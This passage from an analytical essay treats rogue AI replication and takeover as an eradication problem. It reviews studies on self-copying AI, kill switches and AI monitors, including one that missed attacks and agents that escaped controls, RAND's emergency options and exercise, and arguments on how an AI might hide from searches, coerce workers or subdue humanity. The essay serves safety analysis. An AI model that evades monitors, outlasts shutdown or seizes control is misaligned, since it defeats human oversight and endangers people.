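Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours stopping the development of such systems, and in his paper he recommends measures that would let governments stop it. His point about stored files does not depend on that view, but it is strongest for models that many people have downloaded. If someone stole the weights of an unreleased model and was caught quickly, investigators might have only a few copies to find.

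### Would replicating AI become endemic?

*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, an essay written at CeSIA, an AI safety centre in Paris, argues that a sufficiently capable replicating AI would be like an endemic virus. The essay describes an AI that earns enough to rent its own chips and adapts to avoid detection. Shutting down the internet to stop it would disrupt the supply of food to cities. Restarting every machine at the large cloud companies would not be enough, because copies could lie dormant on private computers and individuals could download the model and run it again. If the AI persisted in even one place, it could spread again.

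The author also expects removal efforts to favour copies that hide or resist shutdown, much as DDT spraying favoured resistant mosquitoes, and gives a 60% probability that an AI with these abilities would set off a gradual, irreversible loss of human control. The author is less worried about the first versions, which people might be able to stop if they caused enough disruption, and thinks the number of copies would probably level off.

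In *AI Replication*, Rohlf (2024) considers autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term. A replicating AI would need chips, memory, storage and money. It could earn money from freelance work or rewards for reporting software flaws, but probably not enough to train new models. Crime pays better, but it attracts the police and security researchers.

Money could limit replication. Suppose each copy needs eight chips, an invented number, and rents them at the essay's illustrative price of $1 an hour each. Its rent is $5,760 a month. If it earns $7,200 a month, it can save a month's rent for one new copy every four months. If copies survive two months on average, Re is 0.5 and the population dies out. To start two new copies a month, as in the earlier example, a copy would have to earn three times its rent.

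That limit applies only if copies earn their money legally. Criminals who use ransomware lock a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them. Rohlf puts the average payment in 2024 at about $5 million, which would cover a month's rent for nearly 870 copies. Copies could also take over other people's chips without paying, and how long they survived would then depend on how soon the owners noticed.

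Rohlf also points out that large worms have become less common since the 2010s. Software has become harder to exploit, companies install patches sooner, and organised groups can neutralise a worm while it is still spreading. Attackers also now prefer stealth, because a worm's repeated behaviour gives it away. He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, since defenders can use it to find and repair flaws first.

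His estimate is now partly out of date because it relied on the view that no model could exploit software well enough to spread, which the 2026 tests undermine. The tests do not affect his points about cost and visibility. A model's ability to copy itself also does not show that it would try to do so without instructions.

The two positions are partly compatible. Stored weights could persist indefinitely, as the essay predicts, while hardware costs and quick removal keep the number of running copies low, as Rohlf expects. The main disagreement is over whether defenders could keep Re below 1 among running copies.

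### Catching a rogue AI early

AI companies are building systems to stop a rogue AI before it spreads. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI overhauled its response after AI agents escaped their controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform. An AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe cases.

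Anthropic also uses AI to monitor AI, and it tested its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught eight attacks every time and missed 20 every time. If each check had an independent 30% chance of catching an attack, only about 3% of attacks would escape all ten. Repeated checks with the same monitor added much less protection than independent checks would have, just as ten nights with the same trap may not catch a rat that avoids it. The evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found further weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed.

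MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single agent or everything on a customer's account by blocking the credentials agents need. The switch works only while an agent depends on those credentials. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would not run without a valid licence. Such chips could make unauthorised copying much harder, but every country with access to advanced chips would have to take part, and existing versions of the technology are not secure enough.

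Replication has become less important in some companies' safety policies. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards but stopped doing so in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company can release a model.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study commissioned by the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when AI agents from different organisations interact. They list populations of replicating agents as a possible failure. They also observe that a company can control every agent in its own system, but no central authority governs agents on the open internet. A company's emergency stop therefore works best before any copy leaves its computers.

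### Three emergency options

If a dangerous AI had already spread worldwide, the United States might consider more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, examines three that could have global reach and that the US government might be able to use quickly on its own.

The first option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, producing electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. A strong pulse from one weapon covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching even 10% of the world's land would take about 150 weapons. Nobody knows how much equipment the pulses would destroy. A windowless building with metal siding reduces their strength tenfold, and data centres may offer similar protection. The power grid would probably be damaged more, but people depend on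 it too. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for the start of an attack and retaliate.

The second option is to shut down the internet, which Vermeer considers doing in three ways:

| Method | Main obstacle | How an AI might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the largest networks from directing traffic | Most of these networks are probably outside the United States | Find other routes through smaller networks |
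| Shut down the servers at the top of the system that translates web names into numerical addresses | Twelve organisations run them, three of them based abroad | Use numerical addresses or stored records |
| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables | Use satellites, private links and surviving cables |

Disabling the 10 to 20 largest internet exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. But all three methods would only contain the AI, because existing copies could keep running on local hardware. People would still have to find and remove every copy, and those working in different countries would have to coordinate without the internet. Hospitals, banks and power companies would also lose a network they rely on.

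The third option is to fight the AI with specialised AI. One type, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread through computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Both would have to break into computers and adapt to a capable opponent, so their designers might have to give them much of the independence that made the rogue AI dangerous. A built-in off switch would make them safer, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

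Like the oral polio vaccine, either type of AI could cause outbreaks of its own. But defenders would have an important advantage because they could openly use whole data centres, while a rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines.

Vermeer considers specialised AI the most promising of the three, though still highly speculative. He concludes that existing tools may not offer an effective solution, which makes preventing a crisis especially important, and that governments should plan together before one occurs. His paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, although he expects them to be an important part of any response. The paper is better evidence about the worst case than about an outbreak that defenders discover early.

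### RAND's exercise and preparedness advice

RAND also tested how officials might respond. For *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran an exercise four times in 2025, with 50 participants in total, 17 of them current or former government officials. Each group played senior members of the US National Security Council. Participants were first told that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which had spread worldwide and begun taking over factories.

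The participants first struggled to decide whom to respond to. If China was responsible, they thought the United States would have to prepare for war and deter a move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to secure networks and stop the spread, but they could not easily do both. Some measures made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

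Once they knew the cause, participants in all four runs wanted to attack the AI but did not know how. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far. They wanted experts who could analyse the AI quickly, a way to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything, and backup systems for essential services. Participants in one run said they would also need secure communications, because the AI might have compromised the telephone and computer networks. All four groups wanted a channel for discussing rogue AI with China before a crisis.

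The exercise shows what officials think they lack. The designers wrote both stages of the scenario in advance, including how far the AI would spread, so the exercise cannot show whether officials could have removed it.

Other RAND researchers have recommended preparing for smaller incidents. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition of a loss of control and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. They recommend that governments and companies agree on a definition and on criteria for detecting such an event. They also recommend that governments track large amounts of computing power and consider requiring companies to report incidents, and that AI companies rehearse who alerts whom and prepare fast containment measures.

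Much of this advice resembles the smallpox programme's weekly reports and standard response to each outbreak. Regular exercises would help keep response teams ready in quiet years, when programmes tend to lose staff and funding, as the screwworm programme did. But Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI controls substantial resources before anyone notices.

### How AI copies differ from pests and viruses

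Goats on Raoul Island learned to avoid hunters, but each herd learned mostly from its own experience. AI copies could record how defenders removed one of them and send the record to the rest. The Conficker worm improved only when its human author rewrote it, whereas a capable AI might change its own methods. A removal technique could therefore work against the first few copies and then fail against all the others.

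An AI could also wait out a search. If its copies stopped spreading and used little computing power during the search, detections would fall even though the copies remained. If copies can detect a search and hide from it, repeated empty searches are much weaker evidence of eradication than they are for rats or goats.

Removing copies one at a time would also warn the others. Defenders might do better to find as many as possible first and remove them together, as teams eradicating rodents bait a whole island at once. That would require many companies and governments to act at the same time, and the AI would have longer to spread while they prepared.

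Copying can also be much faster than infection. Smallpox teams had about two weeks between one round of cases and the next. If each AI copy started two new copies a day instead of two a month, defenders would have to remove copies within half a day on average. A committee that met weekly could not keep up, which is the main reason to automate detection and shutdown. With automation, however, a false alarm could shut down systems that people need.

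Other differences favour the defenders. Unlike a rat on an uninhabited island, an AI depends on people to make its chips and usually to supply its electricity. Barnett notes that a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so governments could track new chips more easily than those already sold. Large AI models also cannot run on most of the neglected home computers where Conficker survived. Dependence on people would matter less if an AI could maintain power stations and data centres itself, as Vermeer's worst case assumes.

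Defenders can also use AI to find software flaws, watch networks and remove copies. They would often have legal access to the machines they protect and more computing power. But finding flaws faster would not have stopped Conficker, because the patch was available before the worm appeared. Someone would still have had to install it on the 30% of Windows computers that lacked it, including those whose owners did not know they were at risk.

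## Humanity as the population to be subdued

An AI that treated people as an obstacle could try to exterminate or subdue them. Extermination means killing everyone, and it fails if even a few thousand survive and have children. Subduing people means keeping organised resistance too weak to matter, which corresponds to controlling a pathogen or invasive species rather than eradicating it.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish human extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people might remain numerous and prosperous but lose all real influence over their future. They argue that showing how AI could wreck the world's institutions does not show how it could cause extinction. People live in many places and do not all depend equally on infrastructure, so extinction would require some further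 mechanism for killing every survivor, which permanent disempowerment would not need.

### The arithmetic of the last survivors

Michael Vermeer, who assessed the three emergency options for RAND, also led a RAND study of whether AI could cause human extinction. He describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). His team began with the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for an AI to kill them all. They asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

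A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Going from 8.2 billion people to 820,000 takes four tenfold reductions, and going from there to one person takes almost six more. For a 95% chance that nobody survived, each person's chance of surviving would have to be below about one in 160 billion. For an island with 100,000 mice, the figure was one in two million. The remaining people would also be the hardest to reach, because communities would isolate themselves once they recognised the danger.

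The team concluded that human extinction would be immensely difficult to cause but not impossible. They thought an AI would fail unless it had all four of the capabilities below. The right-hand column covers whether subduing people would require them too.

| Needed for extinction, according to the RAND team | Needed to subdue people? |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | No |
| Control of the physical systems that create the threat | Control of some important systems, but not necessarily the same ones |
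| The ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough | Probably |
| The ability to keep going without people | No, if enough people keep working |

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. An AI could meet the requirements for subduing people well before any AI has all four.

### Control before extermination

Critics of the RAND study reply that an AI could take control first. It would then face little resistance, and if it still wanted to exterminate people, it could take as long as it liked. They point out that conquerors seldom kill most of the people they conquer. In May 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, killing about 1,150 people, or roughly 0.01% of the country's population.

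The example makes the force required look smaller than it was, because the Dutch army had already been losing for several days. But it still shows why dispersal is weak protection against conquest. People live almost everywhere, but their governments, armies and power grids have centres, so humanity is only partly a distributed population. If one person in 10,000 lived beyond an AI's reach, an attempt at extermination would fail, but those 820,000 people, scattered across remote areas, might not threaten its rule.

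Control would also make the survivors easier to find. Indian smallpox teams had to list the residents of each village before vaccinating them, whereas a ruler who already registered, employed and fed people would know where most of them were. The critics therefore have a good answer to the argument from dispersal, but an AI would still need to be able to survive without people before it killed the last of them.

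Critics also object that the team examined only three known threats, and that a much more capable AI might find others. Nobody can rule that out, but the possibility is not evidence that an easier method exists.

The disadvantage of control is that it has to continue. Most of the 75 malaria resurgences followed a weakened control programme. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that the need for continued control would give an AI a reason to exterminate people. People who had built one superintelligence might build a rival, and he thinks killing them would be easier than detecting every attempt. One reply is that even a moderately advanced AI civilisation could keep people from being a serious nuisance for much less than a trillionth of its resources.

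The disagreement depends partly on how powerful the AI is. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that a weaker AI is more likely to kill large numbers of people, because it would otherwise have more trouble securing its position, though it might also spare people to keep human allies. The notes estimate that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. These figures are one researcher's judgement, and the notes describe themselves as "pretty low-effort" and the subject as very speculative.

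Most of the estimated extinction risk comes from AI-run industry expanding until people can no longer live on Earth. Nobody would have to find the last survivors, just as Californian volunteers didn't have to find every worm to eliminate a shellfish parasite, because they removed its hosts. Dispersal protects people against a search, but not against losing their habitat everywhere. The author thinks even a slight preference for keeping people alive would probably prevent this outcome, because sparing them would take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually obtain.

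### People compared with goats and rats

Two of Bomford and O'Brien's three conditions for eradicating a pest would be easy to meet if the target were humanity. No one could immigrate, because the cleared area would be the whole planet. People also reproduce slowly. A population that grows by at most 3% a year declines if it loses more than about 3% of its members annually. The equivalent threshold is 17% for feral horses, 43% for goats and 97% for house mice.

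Slow growth would also make recovery slow. If 820,000 survivors increased by 3% a year, they would need about 310 years to reach 8.2 billion again. Goats growing at 75% a year would make up the same loss in less than 17 years. An interruption that could ruin a campaign against goats would therefore matter much less in a campaign against people.

The remaining condition, reaching every member, is the difficult one, though an individual person is easier to find than a rat. People are large and need food every day, and those in cities mostly depend on regular deliveries. People also carry phones, pay by card and pass in front of cameras. Because they seek company, one person's phone records could lead a searcher to many others, as a collared goat led hunters to its companions.

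People resemble goats more than rats in size, breeding rate and sociability. The main difference from goats is range, since hunters on Santiago had to search one island, whereas people live on every continent and in almost every climate. People can also avoid being tracked through their phones by leaving them behind.

### What happened to large animals that bred slowly

Early human hunting provides some evidence about how slow-breeding populations disappear. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, a review of extinctions during and after the last ice age, counts 134 extinct species of land mammal that weighed at least 100 kilograms on average. Few smaller land animals died out then, except on islands. The review attributes the losses mainly to humans, because extinctions followed the arrival of people and were worst where no earlier human species had lived. Similar climate swings during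 earlier ice ages had not selectively removed large animals.

Large mammals generally have few young. *Reproductive Biology and Its Impact on Body Size* cites several studies that link low reproductive output with a higher risk of extinction, including one on the mammals lost in the last ice age. A population of 100,000 animals that can grow by 3% a year will still grow if hunters kill 2% of it each year. If they kill 5%, it falls to a single animal in about 530 years, and if they kill 10%, in about 150 years.

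New Zealand's moa, large flightless birds, disappeared at roughly the faster of those rates. *An extremely low-density human population exterminated New Zealand moa* (2014) estimates that no more than 2,000 Polynesian settlers lived in the country before the birds vanished from the habitable parts of the eastern South Island. The settlers exterminated them in less than 150 years by hunting them and destroying their habitat. According to Science News' *Few humans were needed to wipe out New Zealand’s moa*, moa lived long, produced few young and had never faced such an efficient predator.

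Hunters apparently did not need a plan to eradicate these animals. People who had other food could keep killing a rare animal whenever they met one, without making a special search for it as the hunters on Raoul Island did. The process was often slow. The review rejects the idea of a rapid "blitzkrieg" across whole continents, and in South America the sites where people killed large animals span about 10,000 years.

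Breeding rate does not fully explain the pattern of extinctions. *Relative demographic susceptibility does not explain the extinction chronology of Sahul's megafauna* found that demographic vulnerability did not account for the order in which species disappeared from Australia and New Guinea. The ability to avoid hunters may also have affected which species survived. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* links extinction to small brains, and mentions a proposal that species living in trees or forests, or active at night, survived more often because they were harder to hunt.

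This history shows that moderate losses can destroy a slow-breeding population if they continue long enough. It is weaker evidence that people would be easy to exterminate, because moa could not understand what was happening to them or organise a response.

### A target that can plan and fight back

The goats on Raoul learned to avoid hunters only after the hunting began. People can prepare before an attack, store food, hide, and warn others on the far side of the world. An AI might try to block or falsify those warnings, but people can carry messages in person, though much more slowly.

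People, unlike screwworms, could also fight back by sabotaging what their opponent depends on, which for an AI would include power supplies, data centres and chip factories. Militants kept polio vaccinators out of parts of Waziristan for years without defeating Pakistan's army. A fairly small armed group can therefore keep a much stronger opponent from working freely in difficult terrain, though this is far from defeating it everywhere.

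The disease campaigns also had help from the people they were trying to reach, such as villagers who reported smallpox and herders who vaccinated cattle. An AI hostile to people could not expect them to help willingly if they knew its aim, so it would have to deceive, pay or threaten them.

But people might not act together against an AI. They might not even know who had attacked them, as in the first stage of RAND's exercise. An AI could exploit that confusion or offer one group an advantage over another, and the people who helped it would not need to know what they were ultimately supporting.

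### What an AI could not afford while it needed workers

An AI that killed everyone before robots could maintain its chips and power supply would destroy itself. In a January 2026 post for Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about the future of AI, Ajeya Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra, who works at METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate how many people AI needs now and when it might need none. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. Lee agrees with that rough figure, but they disagree about how fast it will fall. Cotra thinks AI self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, whereas Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and expects it to take about 50.

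Lee doubts that robots will soon match human hands or become cheap and durable enough. A robot that breaks down every week needs someone to repair it. Many skills are also not written down. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart semiconductor production if everyone in the industry disappeared, even if the machines and textbooks remained. Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason to train AI on these skills, and that more capable systems could learn unfamiliar tasks by trial and error.

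If an AI needed 30 million particular workers, a disaster that killed 10% of people at random would kill about three million of them, and the surviving workers would still depend on farmers, doctors and drivers. An AI at this stage could not withstand mass killing, famine or a long general strike. A weak AI might have the most reason to kill people for its own security, but it would probably also lose the most by doing so.

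An AI that needs human labour has a reason to keep people alive, but much less reason to leave them free. Planned Obsolescence describes it as plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while still needing people for important physical work. Workers could bargain by threatening to stop working, but an AI might threaten or pay them in return.

The number of workers matters because a small group is easier to coerce. Cotra and Lee discuss whether a few thousand people could eventually do the tasks that robots cannot. Cotra warns that once the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to sustain a takeover. Lee thinks the work is too dispersed for so few people to do. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its tasks, that person has to be in Chile, and similar jobs exist all over the world.

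### Taxing people instead of killing them

People's work might protect them even from an AI too strong to defeat. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry A. Thompson (2025) models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare but wants something people produce. If it takes everything, people have no reason to produce as much again. Suppose seizing everything yields 100 units this year and 10 in every later year, while a tax yields 40 every year. The tax is worth more to the AI if it values a unit received next year at more than two-thirds of a unit received this year.

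Rats and goats have no comparable bargaining power, because the people hunting them don't want anything they produce. In Thompson's model, people can also move to the territory of a rival AI, or refuse to produce a surplus until the AI pays in advance. The worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor escape from it, and the AI cares little about the future. Thompson therefore warns that giving AIs only short-term goals, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, could backfire.

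In the model, an AI has a reason to subdue people rather than exterminate them. Thompson compares the result to rule by a rational autocrat, or even a rational slave-owner. The model depends on people's output remaining worth having. Thompson argues that it would, because an AI could use its computing power for more valuable work than mining zinc. Soares points out that horses lost most of their economic value when people invented cars, and their numbers fell dramatically. If machines could produce more from the land and energy that people use, an AI without any concern for people would have little reason to keep them.

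*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how people could lose that protection without being attacked. AI systems could outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. As people's share of spending shrank, businesses might stop supplying essential goods, leaving many people struggling to meet basic needs in a rich economy. Workers' strikes would then have little effect, because the economy would no longer depend on their labor.
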